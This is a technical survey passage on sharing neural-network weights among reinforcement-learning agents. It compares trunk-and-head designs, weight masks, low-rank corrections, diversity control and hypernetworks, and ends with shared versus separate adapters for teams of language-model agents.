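Suppose two agents again receive the same observation, $x = 10$, and need opposite actions. The trunk has one weight $w$ and each head has one weight $v_i$, so agent $i$ chooses the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-v_i w x})$. If all three weights start at 0.1, the two agents' gradients for $w$ are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. The gradients for the heads are also 0.25 and −0.25, but they apply to different weights. After one step of size 1, the head weights are 0.35 and −0.15. The gradients for $w$ are then 0.85 and 0.37, so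 increasing $w$ helps both agents.

Heads can only use the features that the trunk computes. If one agent has to respond to the nearest evader and another to the nearest obstacle, a trunk with a single output cannot serve both agents.

The number of weights depends on which layers the agents share. Suppose ten agents each have ten inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and five actions.

| Arrangement | Weights for ten agents |
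|---|---|
| Full sharing | 18,565 |
| Common trunk, separate heads | 24,370 |
| Separate first layers, common later layers | 31,237 |
| Separate networks | 185,650 |

A head in this network has only 645 weights. The trunk's weights count once, however many agents use it, and *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* counts shared layers the same way when measuring the capacity of a team's policies.

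Policy heads can be larger than the trunk. *Efficient Learning in Chinese Checkers* (Gu and Adhikari, 2024) describes a network for a six-player version of the game with 973 possible actions, so each policy head has about 63,000 weights, while the trunk has 46,000. By this count, sharing the trunk saves only about 35% of the weights that six separate networks would need.

Gu and Adhikari compared full sharing, a common trunk with separate heads, and separate networks. The full-sharing policy won more than 90% of games against random opponents after fewer than 50,000 steps, while separate networks took almost 200,000. The common trunk was only slightly slower than full sharing. All three eventually won every game. When the trained policies played one another, the full-sharing policy was clearly the best.

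Separate heads are of little use in this game because the program rotates the board so that every player sees its own pieces at the top, and all players have the same goal. Each head therefore has to learn the same thing from a sixth of the data.

*Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines common and individual weights in another way. Its method, CDS, computes each agent's action values by adding the output of a shared network to that of the agent's own network. Yu and colleagues found that CDS won 90% of battles on the MMM2 map, compared with 85% for QMIX, but only 21% on the map with 21 enemy marines, where QMIX won 30%.

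### Separate input layers

The reverse arrangement gives each agent its own first layers and shares the later ones. It suits agents with different sensors, because each can translate its observations into a common form. It also lets agents respond differently to the same observation, since their first layers can encode it differently.

*Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* compares partial sharing with full sharing and separate networks on ten tasks. Under partial sharing, the agents had their own input layers and a common memory layer. This arrangement had the highest final reward in four tasks and the second highest in the other six.

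The table shows five of the tasks and their role diversity, as listed in Siyi Hu's *Towards a Unified Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2024). Role diversity compares how often agents choose each action over a short stretch of play. Unlike SND, it includes differences that arise because agents see different things.

| Task | Role diversity | Separate networks | Separate input layers | Full sharing |
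|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, SimpleSpread | 14.1 | −455 | −422 | −400 |
| Particles, DoubleSpread-4 | 19.5 | 214 | 113 | 27 |
| StarCraft, 2m | 12.2 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| StarCraft, 4m vs 4z | 19.3 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 12.8 |
| StarCraft, 1s1m1h1M vs 5z | 22.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 |

Full sharing did best in the two tasks with the lowest diversity and worst in the other three. Partial sharing was safer than either full sharing or separate networks, but on DoubleSpread-4 it earned about half as much reward as separate networks.

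Role diversity is hard to use as a guide before training, because the researchers measured it in teams already trained with separate networks. It also changes within a single battle. On one map, four marines first looked for good positions, then all attacked the same enemy, then acted separately once the enemy had broken their formation. Their actions were most alike in the middle phase, so no fixed choice of shared layers suits the whole battle equally well.

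Both arrangements share or separate whole layers of the network. *Kaleidoscope* (2024) works at a finer level by learning masks that switch off different weights for different agents. Tessera and colleagues use a hypernetwork to generate each agent's weights.

### Sharing the critic but not the policy

If agents receive a joint reward, they all have the same expected return from a given state, so a shared critic can learn it from pooled data without conflicting targets.

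Individual rewards make a common critic harder to train. Suppose the expected return in some state is 4 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. A critic that cannot distinguish the agents learns the average, 2, so an action that is no better or worse than usual appears to have an advantage of +2 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2. Separate critics avoid this problem, and so does a common critic with a label or a head for each agent.

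A critic with several heads also needs useful common features. Chu and Ye tested such a critic in Multi-Walker, where agents carry a package together but receive different rewards. With one actor shared by all the agents, the critic with a common trunk and separate heads did badly, while fully separate critics did about as well as MADDPG, which shares nothing. Chu and Ye blamed poor common features and expected the design to work better with images, where agents can share the layers that detect visual patterns.

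A common critic does not guarantee that separate policies will learn well. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO, with a shared actor, and HAPPO, with separate actors, both using a central critic. After ten million steps, MAPPO won 93% of battles on MMM2 and HAPPO won 11%. With eight marines and three medivacs, their win rates were close, at 38% for MAPPO and 41% for HAPPO. HAPPO also updates its agents one at a time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing the actor.

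*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that one shared actor with a separate network for the critic worked best on StarCraft maps. Sharing early layers between the actor and critic made results worse. Using separate networks for all components made learning much faster on easy maps but failed completely on the hardest ones.

### Which harms remain

These experiments measured returns, but not how strongly the agents' policies oscillate or how far one agent's fault spreads, so the last two columns of the table follow from the update rules.

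| Arrangement | Different roles | Changing together | Spread of a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | Between groups | Within each group | Within the group |
| Regrouping | Between groups, which can change | Within each group and at mergers | Within the group, and to others after a merger |
| Common trunk, separate heads | If the trunk has the right features | Through the trunk | Through the trunk |
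| Separate input layers | If the input layers learn different codes | Through the later layers | Through the later layers |
| Common critic, separate policies | Yes | No common policy step | Through the advantages |

Grouping alone does not stop oscillation. If ten delivery robots form two groups of five, and both groups start in the same crowded corridor, all ten can still switch to the other corridor at the same time. Once the groups' policies differ, the robots can settle with five in each corridor. A single deterministic policy cannot produce this split if all the robots have the same observation.

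Groups limit the spread of a fault even if a designer chooses them at random, as Weng and Lee did with their ten Q-networks. Regrouping weakens this protection, because merging a faulty network with a sound one can damage both groups' policies. Averaging weights is risky even without a fault, since the average of two good networks may have neither network's skills.

When agents share a trunk but have their own heads, a pursuer that assigns an advantage of −6 to a good move directly damages only its own head, but its update to the trunk can still outweigh those of four accurate pursuers. A shared critic can spread errors even when agents share no policy weights. If the critic underestimates the value of a situation by 3, a bad action with a true advantage of −1 appears to have an advantage of +2, and every agent that takes such an action there becomes more likely to repeat it.

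## One shared network with individual adjustments

Separate heads and input layers give each agent its own copy of a whole layer. Another option is to keep one complete network for the team and adjust it for each agent. The adjustment can switch off some weights, or add a correction to the weights or the network's output. A second network can also generate each agent's weights.

### Switching off some of the weights

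A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $M_i$ for agent $i$'s mask, the agent uses

$$\theta_i = \theta \odot M_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own entry in the mask. Suppose two agents receive the same observation $x$, and the network's output is $(w_1+w_2)x$ with $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. If agent 1 keeps only the first weight and agent 2 keeps only the second, their outputs are $0.5x$ and $-0.5x$, so they respond in opposite ways. Each agent's experience changes only the weights it keeps, so these two agents can't interfere with each other. Where masks overlap, the gradients add up as they do under full sharing.

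The simplest masks stay fixed throughout training. SNP, a 2023 method that *Kaleidoscope* uses as a baseline, switches off a random set of neurons for each agent before training. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives each type of agent its own region of the shared network. This adds no weights to train, but someone has to decide the agent types first.

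Kaleidoscope learns the masks during training. Each agent has a number $s_i^{(k)}$ for every weight $k$, and keeps the weight only if

$$|\theta^{(k)}| > \sigma\big(s_i^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a threshold between 0 and 1. With $s = -2$ the threshold is 0.12, and with $s = -4$ it is 0.018, so a weight of 0.05 is off for the first agent and on for the second.

Nothing in this rule stops the agents from learning the same mask. Kaleidoscope therefore adds a term to the training objective that favours different masks:

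$$\sum_{i \neq j} \big\lVert \theta \odot (M_i - M_j)\big\rVert_1.$$

For each pair of agents, this is the total size of the weights that only one of them uses. Masks also tend to switch off more and more of the network, so at regular intervals the program resets some of the weights that no agent uses.

Kaleidoscope performed best overall in 11 scenarios, including simulated robots and SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft challenge. In a hunting game with two prey, four agents with learned masks split into two groups, while agents that shared all their parameters chased the same prey.

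Masking alone did not produce these gains. Performance fell without the term that pushes the masks apart, which the researchers attribute to each policy having fewer weights. Fixed masks and masks that switched off whole neurons also did worse. On the robot tasks, Kaleidoscope also uses masks to make several critics from one network. Replacing these critics with two independent ones lowered returns from the start of training, so some of its lead there comes from better value estimates rather than from how the agents share a policy.

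When the agents act, a masked network requires 68% to 90% of the arithmetic of labelled full sharing. This saves time only if the hardware or software can skip scattered zeros. Training takes more resources, because every agent needs a threshold for every weight.

### Masking singular values

Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, reduce this cost by masking something smaller than the weights. They write each layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, using the singular value decomposition:

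$$W = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top.$$

Part $j$ detects the pattern $v_j$ in the layer's inputs and adds the pattern $u_j$, scaled by the singular value $s_j$, to the layer's outputs. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 weights but only 128 singular values.

In Prism, all agents share the patterns. They also share some of the singular values, and each agent multiplies the others by its own mask:

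$$m_{ij} = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{s_j}{s_{\max}} - \sigma(t_{ij})\Big).$$

If a part's strength is 0.8 times the largest and the agent's threshold is 0.3, the mask is 0.5, which halves the part's strength for that agent. The mask lies between 0 and 1, so an agent can weaken or remove a part but cannot reverse it or add a pattern of its own.

For a square layer with $d$ inputs and $n$ agents, weight masks require $(n+1)d^2$ trained parameters, and Prism requires at most $2d^2+d+nd$. With ten agents and $d = 128$, weight masks require 180,224 parameters and Prism at most 34,176. Kim and colleagues also measured the share of total storage used by agent-specific masks in a simulated swimmer whose joints are separate agents.

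| Agents | SNP | Kaleidoscope | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 66.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 8.9% | 94.0% | 1.7% |
| 128 | 24.9% | 99.2% | 8.3% |
| 1,024 | 32.0% | 99.9% | 14.8% |

Prism performed about as well as the other methods or better on foraging, SMACv2 and robot tasks, and its performance stayed stable with half as many weights as separate networks use. Some of the gain came from the new way of writing the matrix. On the four-legged Ant, a labelled shared network in this form did better than an ordinary one even without masks. Adding masks and a term that favours differences between them improved the result further.

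### Adding a low-rank correction to the weights

An agent can also add to the shared weights instead of removing some of them. Zhang, Kapoor and Sun (2025), in *Low-Rank Agent-Specific Adaptation (LoRASA) for Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, borrowed a technique for adapting large language models. For each layer, agent $i$ uses

$$W_i = W + A_i B_i^\top.$$

If the layer's weight matrix is $d$ by $k$, then $A_i$ is $d$ by $r$ and $B_i$ is $k$ by $r$, so the correction has $r(d+k)$ weights. The rank $r$ is the number of new input and output patterns that the agent can add. With $r = 8$, a 128 by 128 layer needs 2,048 extra weights per agent instead of the 16,384 in a full matrix.

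Training has two phases:

1. All agents train one shared network with labels until it is improving steadily.
2. The program freezes the shared weights, and each agent trains only its own correction, using only its own experience.

Freezing the shared weights stops gradient interference, and a faulty update in the second phase harms only one agent. But any error already in the frozen weights still affects each agent unless that agent learns a correction that cancels it. The agents also stop pooling their data, which could hurt learning where rewards are rare.

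Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four robot tasks and four StarCraft maps, adding it to MAPPO and to A2PO, in which agents update in turn. It often outperformed full sharing with agent labels and matched or outperformed separate networks while using far fewer weights than they did. Full sharing did better on the map 3s5z vs 3s6z. On a humanoid body split between two agents, MAPPO made no real progress with or without the corrections, so the method needs a shared policy that already works.

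The best time to switch phases depended on the task and the algorithm. On Ant, it was after about 4 million of 12 million training steps. On the map MMM2, it was after 2 million steps with A2PO and 7 million with MAPPO. Switching earlier with MAPPO only matched the performance of full sharing. Rank-8 corrections often did as well as full-rank ones or better, but a rank of 4 was sometimes too low. Correcting only the output layer, which resembles giving each agent its own head, worked well, but correcting all layers generally worked better.

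Zhang and colleagues argue that low rank is enough because the differences between agents' best weights should lie close to a small subspace. They assume this in their supporting proposition, which bounds the error in the weights, but a small weight error can still cause a large loss of return. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to agents that share a frozen language model.

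### Adding a rescaled correction to the output

Diversity Control, or DiCo, is the method behind the rowing experiment, in which Bettini and colleagues trained teams at fixed values of System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between agents' policies. Each agent's output is the sum of a common policy $\pi_h$ and its own deviation $\delta_i$, which the method rescales:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\text{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\text{SND}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)}\,\delta_i(o).$$

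Here $\text{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the diversity the designer chose. Suppose two agents' deviations are 0.3 and −0.1 for every observation, so their SND is 0.4, and the designer wants 1.2. The scale factor is 3, which turns the deviations into 0.9 and −0.3. If the common policy outputs 0.1, the agents apply forces of 1.0 and −0.2, which differ by 1.2.

The proof works the same way. The common part cancels when two agents' outputs are compared, and multiplying every deviation by a constant multiplies every distance by that constant. The program estimates the current diversity from recent training data and smooths the estimate over successive batches. The method applies only to continuous actions because it adds and rescales the numbers that describe an action.

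DiCo leaves the reward unchanged and restricts which sets of policies the agents can learn. In a game of tag with two chasers, unconstrained agents of the same design settled at an SND of about 0.3 and ran after their target. With the SND preset to 0.3, the reward was the same. With it preset to 0.6, the chasers learned to cut off the target's escape or approach from both sides, and their reward almost doubled. When four agents had to collect four pieces of food, unconstrained agents sometimes still pursued the same piece at the end of training, while agents with the SND preset to 6 learned the best policy.

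### When the preset diversity is wrong

A preset that is too low keeps agents from taking the roles they need. Bettini and colleagues trained two agents that had to move to different goals. With a preset of 0, both stopped halfway between the goals, and performance improved as the preset rose. A preset that is too high, as it was for some of the rowers, forces agents to differ even where they should act alike. In another task, training improved when the preset was lower than the diversity that unconstrained agents developed.

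A good preset for a small team may not suit a larger one. Tessera and colleagues used Bettini and colleagues' value of 1.2 for two agents with different goals. They then tried 1.2 and 2.4 for four agents, and 1.2 and 4.8 for eight, but in both cases the method worked best with the constraint switched off. The same happened when some agents shared goals. They tried only two values for each larger team, so a better preset may exist, but finding one requires more training runs.

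SND falls as more agents fill the same roles, which is part of the difficulty. If two agents in different roles do best at a distance of 1.2, eight agents divided equally between those roles have an SND of 0.69. Presetting SND to 1.2 for the eight agents would multiply every difference between the roles by 1.75.

Bettini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the target diversity requires some knowledge of the task. They suggest searching for the target in an outer loop, or setting only a minimum or maximum so that the method rescales the deviations only when diversity leaves the permitted range.

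### Generating each agent's weights

HyperMARL, the method that Tessera and colleagues proposed after studying agent labels, uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork $h$ has its own weights $\psi$. It receives a description $e_i$ of agent $i$ and produces that agent's policy weights:

$$\theta_i = h_\psi(e_i).$$

The policy network then receives the observation, but no label. Training changes $\psi$, which all agents share.

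In the simplest version, $e_i$ is the agent's one-hot label and the hypernetwork is linear. The hypernetwork has one row of weights $R_i$ for each agent and a shared bias $b$, so $\theta_i = R_i + b$. Without the bias, this is the same as having separate networks, as Tessera and colleagues point out. Each agent's label selects its own row, and that agent's gradient updates no other row.

With the bias, the agents share part of every update. The row $R_i$ receives only agent $i$'s gradient, and $b$ receives the sum of all of them, so one step changes agent $i$'s weights by

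$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\Big(g_i + \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k\Big).$$

If two agents have opposite gradients of 2.5 and −2.5, the sum is zero and each agent still moves as it would with a separate network. If both gradients are 2.5, each agent moves three times as far. A large majority can still outweigh a minority. If nine agents have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has −1, the first step moves the tenth agent by $7\alpha$ in the wrong direction, and its own row has to correct this later.

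The more flexible version is a small network with a hidden layer. It describes each agent by a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Its gradient splits into two factors for each agent:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_{i=1}^n \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)}_{H_i}\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid o_i)\big]}_{Z_i}.$$

The agent part, $H_i$, depends on the embedding and $\psi$, but not on the agent's observations in the sampled play. The observation part, $Z_i$, is the ordinary policy gradient for that agent's own network. In a labelled shared network, by contrast, the label and the observation enter the same layer, so every sample's gradient mixes the two.

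This split does not remove interference by itself. To a first approximation, agent $k$'s experience changes agent $i$'s weights by $\alpha H_i^\top H_k Z_k$. For a linear hypernetwork without a bias, this change is zero when $i$ and $k$ are different agents. With a hidden layer, it depends on how similarly the hypernetwork responds to the two agents' embeddings, and training can adjust that similarity. The average cosine distance between four agents' embeddings fell from 1.00 to 0.88 when they had to reach the same goal, but stayed at about 1.01 when their goals differed.

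### How HyperMARL performed

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents. They compared it with labelled full sharing, separate networks, DiCo, HAPPO, Kaleidoscope and SePS, though not with every method on every task.

In Dispersion, where labelled sharing had failed, HyperMARL matched the return and behavioural diversity of separate networks. Its policy gradients also varied less than those of labelled sharing. It had the highest average return on three of four simulated robots, and it was the only method with a shared policy network that learned steadily on the 17-agent humanoid. When agents had to navigate to goals, it generally matched or outperformed both labelled sharing and separate networks, and its lead was clearest with eight agents.

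To test whether the split gradient mattered, the researchers gave the hypernetwork the observation as well as the embedding. Performance fell in both Dispersion and the humanoid task. This supports their explanation, although the change also made the hypernetwork's job harder, because it had to produce new weights for every observation. In a second test, they removed the scaling that gives the generated weights a sensible initial size. This hurt performance only slightly in Dispersion but a lot in the humanoid task.

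### Counting the weights for ten agents

The table uses the ten-agent example from the previous section, where one network has 18,565 weights including biases. For each adjustment, it counts all the policy parameters learned in training, ignoring the inputs for labels.

| Arrangement | Ten agents | Each further agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 18,565 | 0 |
| Prism, all singular values masked | 36,647 | 143 |
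| Low-rank corrections, rank 8 | 60,725 | 4,216 |
| Separate networks | 185,650 | 18,565 |
| Linear hypernetwork, no common bias | 185,650 | 18,565 |
| Linear hypernetwork with a common bias | 204,215 | 18,565 |
| Learned weight masks | 204,215 | 18,565 |
| DiCo with full-size deviation networks | 204,215 | 18,565 |
| Hypernetwork with a hidden layer | 1,207,085 | 4 |

Learned masks, DiCo and the linear hypernetwork with a bias all train one more network's worth of parameters than separate networks do. They may have an advantage because the agents learn partly from one another's data. Masks save storage after training, because the thresholds can then be discarded and each mask entry stored as a single bit. The ten masks then need as much space as about 5,800 ordinary 32-bit weights.

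Low-rank corrections save the most weights in wide layers. In the output layer here, a rank-8 correction has 1,064 weights, more than the 640 in a full correction.

The last row is for a hypernetwork with four numbers per embedding and 64 hidden neurons, as in one of the Dispersion experiments. The hypernetwork has 18,565 outputs, so it is 65 times the size of the network it generates. It needs fewer weights than separate networks only if the team has at least 66 agents. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that the hypernetwork is large and suggest generating the weights in chunks or as low-rank matrices.

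### Rewarding agents for being different

All these designs make it possible for agents to differ. A designer can also reward them for doing so. CDS, the method from *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory $\tau$, the history of what it observed and did:

$$I(\tau;\text{id}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\tau\mid\text{id})}{p(\tau)}\right].$$

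This measures how much an agent's behaviour reveals about which agent it is. For two agents, it is zero if they behave identically and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if they never produce the same trajectory. CDS approximates it with a bonus for actions and resulting observations that are more typical of one agent than of the team as a whole.

The bonus changes the agents' objective. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 1 for doing the same job and 0.8 for doing different ones. If the bonus is $\beta$ times the mutual information, doing different jobs gives a higher total once $\beta$ exceeds 0.29, although the team's real reward is lower. Bettini and colleagues designed DiCo to avoid this problem.

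CDS also penalises the size of what each agent's own network adds to the shared action values, which encourages agents to rely on the shared network unless the benefit of differing outweighs the penalty. In a maze with four side rooms, the individual networks mattered most while the agents were travelling to different rooms. Inside the rooms, the agents relied mainly on the shared network to search for food.

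CDS won more often than four other methods in three football scenarios and on four very hard StarCraft maps. On one map with six units against 24, one unit learned to lure most of the enemies away while its teammates defeated the rest. Removing the penalty sharply reduced the win rate in football, so unlimited diversity was harmful. When all agents shared one labelled network, adding the reward for being different made football results worse than those of QPLEX, the method that CDS builds on. The reward was therefore of little use in football unless the networks also had individual parts.

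Later comparisons were less favourable. CDS trailed QMIX on Yu and colleagues' map with 21 enemy marines. Tessera and colleagues left CDS out of their experiments, partly because an earlier comparison had found it did worse than both full sharing and separate networks.

### Tasks that need uniform behaviour

Individual adjustments mostly stop helping when agents need to act alike, but they may do little harm. CDS performed about the same as its competitors on 5m vs 6m and 3s vs 5z, two maps that the CDS paper describes as calling for uniform behaviour. HyperMARL reached about the same final win rates as full sharing on SMAX, a StarCraft-like benchmark, although full sharing sometimes learned slightly faster on the easier maps. With Prism, sharing more of the singular values among all agents sped up learning on a StarCraft map but made little difference on Ant.

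On the 20-agent SMAX map, HyperMARL won between 9% and 45% of battles, depending on the sizes of its hidden layers and embeddings. Smaller embeddings generally did better, perhaps because they make it easier for agents to learn similar behaviour. Labelled full sharing won 42% at the same learning rate, which was its best.

It is also unclear which tasks need uniform behaviour. In Fu and colleagues' tests, labels greatly improved a shared network's results on the 5m vs 6m map, and Zhang and colleagues also found that StarCraft units of the same type need to behave differently. Similar scores on such a map may therefore mean that every method produced enough diversity, rather than that the task didn't need any.

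### Who tuned the baselines

In most of these comparisons, the researchers who proposed a method also chose its settings. Tessera and colleagues ran the older methods with their original code and published settings, on tasks for which their designers had tuned them. This is fairer than using untuned baselines, but in Blind-particle Spread they also tuned HyperMARL for every scenario, searching two learning rates and two hypernetwork sizes. HyperMARL scored 1% to 5% better than SePS there, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the navigation tasks with four and eight agents, they tuned the learning rate and clipping limit for every method.

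Kim and colleagues chose the strength of Prism's diversity term separately for each benchmark, using 5.0 for foraging and StarCraft and 0.1 for the robots, but kept the baselines' pruning ratio at 0.1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues compared four switching points for the low-rank corrections on Ant and MMM2, while full sharing had no such setting to tune. The best of four noisy training curves tends to look better than a single curve even if the method has no real advantage. Zhang and colleagues also left masks out of their comparison because an agent's masked network can be much smaller than the others, so a poor result could come from its size.

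The most direct comparison between two of these methods found little difference. Tessera and colleagues compared Kaleidoscope, using settings its designers had tuned for robot tasks, with HyperMARL and with separate policy networks that shared a critic. The table gives the average return over the middle half of the results.

| Robot | Separate policies | Kaleidoscope | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
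| Ant | 5,270 | 6,161 | 5,887 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,777 | 6,901 | 7,057 |
| Walker | 5,772 | 6,664 | 7,058 |
| Swimmer, ten agents | 454 | 462 | 466 |

The confidence intervals of Kaleidoscope and HyperMARL overlap on all four robots, and those of the separate policies overlap with the best score on every robot except Ant. On HalfCheetah, the intervals run from about 3,000 to more than 8,000 and are far wider than the gaps between the methods. HyperMARL used two critics and Kaleidoscope used five, so even a clear difference in scores would not have shown which way of adjusting a shared policy works better.

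## Shared weights among language-model agents

Many teams of language-model agents consist of one model in several roles. Each role has its own prompt, such as one for solving a problem and another for checking the solution, and a program passes text between the roles. Like an agent label, the role prompt lets agents with the same weights behave differently. Unlike a one-hot label, it has some effect before any further training, because the model can already follow instructions.

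Language models usually learn separately and without training in coordination, so *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues) treats their collaboration as a cooperative multi-agent problem. Training often changes only an adapter, a low-rank correction to the weights, while the original model stays frozen. All roles can use one adapter, or each type of role can have its own. Roles with separate adapters still share some of their weights, because they all use the same frozen model.

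Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates advantages without a critic. The team attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward $R$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With group mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of an attempt is

$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. In the simplest version, every role in an attempt receives the same advantage. A solver that found the right answer is therefore penalised if another role discards that answer.

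### Thirty-six training runs

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate adapters in three kinds of team:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back. The generator has up to three attempts in mathematics and two in programming.
- In Voting, three copies of a generator (the voters) answer independently, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
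- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

They trained each team on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B). They did this with separate adapters and with a shared adapter, for a total of 36 runs. Copies of the same role used the same adapter in both arrangements. The table gives the highest percentage of test problems solved during the first 300 training steps, with separate adapters first and the shared adapter second. The last column gives the result for one model trained alone and giving one response.

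| Task and model | Eval-Opt | Voting | Orch-Workers | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 39.5 / 29.5 | 28.5 / 28.3 | 36.0 / 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 57.6 / 50.5 | 50.9 / 46.5 | 55.5 / 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 75.2 / 65.8 | 68.1 / 59.4 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.6 |
| Programming, 0.6B | 15.3 / 13.2 | 13.1 / 11.7 | 15.9 / 14.6 | 11.8 |
| Programming, 1.7B | 22.7 / 16.2 | 18.9 / 16.7 | 21.8 / 19.0 | 19.4 |
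| Programming, 4B | 30.3 / 38.1 | 32.2 / 29.7 | 33.6 / 31.3 | 33.3 |

Zeng and colleagues treat gaps of two points or less as ties. By that standard, separate adapters led in 13 of the 18 pairs, and the shared adapter led only for Eval-Opt on programming at 4B, where the run with separate adapters stopped much earlier. When they compared programming runs over similar numbers of steps, separate adapters clearly led only for Eval-Opt at the two smaller sizes. The evidence for separate adapters therefore comes mainly from mathematics.

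Each run used a single random seed, so the experiment does not measure how much the results would vary across seeds. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same problems they scored it on, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

Training the whole team was often no better than training one model. Zeng and colleagues trained a model alone, then used it in every role of each team without training the team together. On mathematics with 1.7B-parameter models, it scored 50.2% in Voting and 58.5% in Orch-Workers, close to or above the trained teams. A simple vote among three of its responses scored 57.8%, well above either trained version of Voting. Only the trained Eval-Opt team with separate adapters clearly beat the model trained alone in the same structure, by 57.6% to 48.4%.

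The two roles in Eval-Opt learned to work together. At 4B, the generator with its own adapter solved 40% of problems on its first attempt, but the team solved 75% by the end. With the shared adapter, the figures were 61% and 68%. The separately trained generator finished its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. Otherwise it reached the limit of 5,120 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the evaluator sent the unfinished attempt back. Some of the benefit came from being able to write more tokens in total, since the model trained alone scored 76.3% when it could write 15,360 tokens in one response.

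According to the theory in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, specialised policies save less data when their subtasks depend on one another. Yet Eval-Opt, the team whose roles responded most closely to each other, gained the most from training. These results are compatible because the theory concerns how much data a team needs, whereas Eval-Opt gained from a strategy that a single response could not use.

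### How a short answer can dominate training

In Voting on mathematics at 1.7B, the shared adapter learned more slowly than the separate ones, although its weights moved further in each training step. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of this to how the training loss combines outputs of different lengths. The program averages the loss over the tokens in each output, then over outputs. The aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and each voter's averaged 2,241, so an aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token.

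A simplified calculation shows the effect on the gradient. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of the same length but in an unrelated direction. These gradients partly cancel, and the average of $L$ of them has a length proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. The aggregator and the three voters together then contribute

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{163}} \approx 0.078 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{2241}} \approx 0.037.$$

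The aggregator contributes 68% of the total but writes only about 2% of the tokens. If every token counted equally, the contributions would be $\sqrt{163} \approx 12.8$ and $\sqrt{3 \times 2241} \approx 82.0$, and the aggregator's share would be 13%.

The measured share was even larger than calculated, ranging from 76% to 90% during the 1.7B run and from 91% to 96% at 4B. In programming at 1.7B, where the aggregator and voters wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was only 15% to 33%.

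The optimiser scales its steps to the usual size of the gradient, so when the aggregator contributes a larger share of the gradient, less of each step goes to the voters. This differs from gradient interference because it can happen even if the roles' gradients do not conflict. When the roles had separate adapters, the aggregator's gradient was about as dominant, but it changed only the aggregator's own adapter.

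To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's loss by the ratio of its role's average output length to the average length of all outputs. With the lengths above, this ratio is 1.30 for a voter and 0.09 for the aggregator. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The last column covers a further test with separate adapters, in which the voters' adapter took fewer optimiser steps.

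| Training step | Separate adapters | Shared adapter | Shared, reweighted | Separate, fewer voter steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 41.9 |
| 190 | 50.9 | 41.1 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| 300 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 34.7 | 54.2 |
| 400 | not tested | 48.6 | not tested | 56.3 |

Reweighting made the shared adapter learn almost as fast as the separate ones and reach nearly the same peak. It closed 56% of the early gap between voters in the two arrangements, so the unequal gradient shares probably explain about half of that gap. But the reweighted adapter then lost 14.5 points, even more than the separate adapters did.

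### Why accuracy fell after its peak

With separate adapters, the problem occurred in the voters, the role that had parallel copies. The three voters produced 1,536 outputs per training step, and each optimiser step used 512, so their adapter took three optimiser steps for every one taken by the aggregator's adapter. By step 290, the voters' entropy, a measure of how random their token choices were, had risen to 12 times its early level. The share of their outputs that reached the length limit rose from 22% at step 130 to 47% at step 300.

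In the test with fewer steps, Zeng and colleagues combined all the voters' outputs into one optimiser step. Accuracy reached 60.9% at step 470, ten points above the earlier peak with separate adapters. The original gap between separate and shared adapters was 4.4 points, so this optimiser setting mattered more than whether the adapters were shared. Part of the gain came from longer training, which would not have helped under the original setting because accuracy was already falling.

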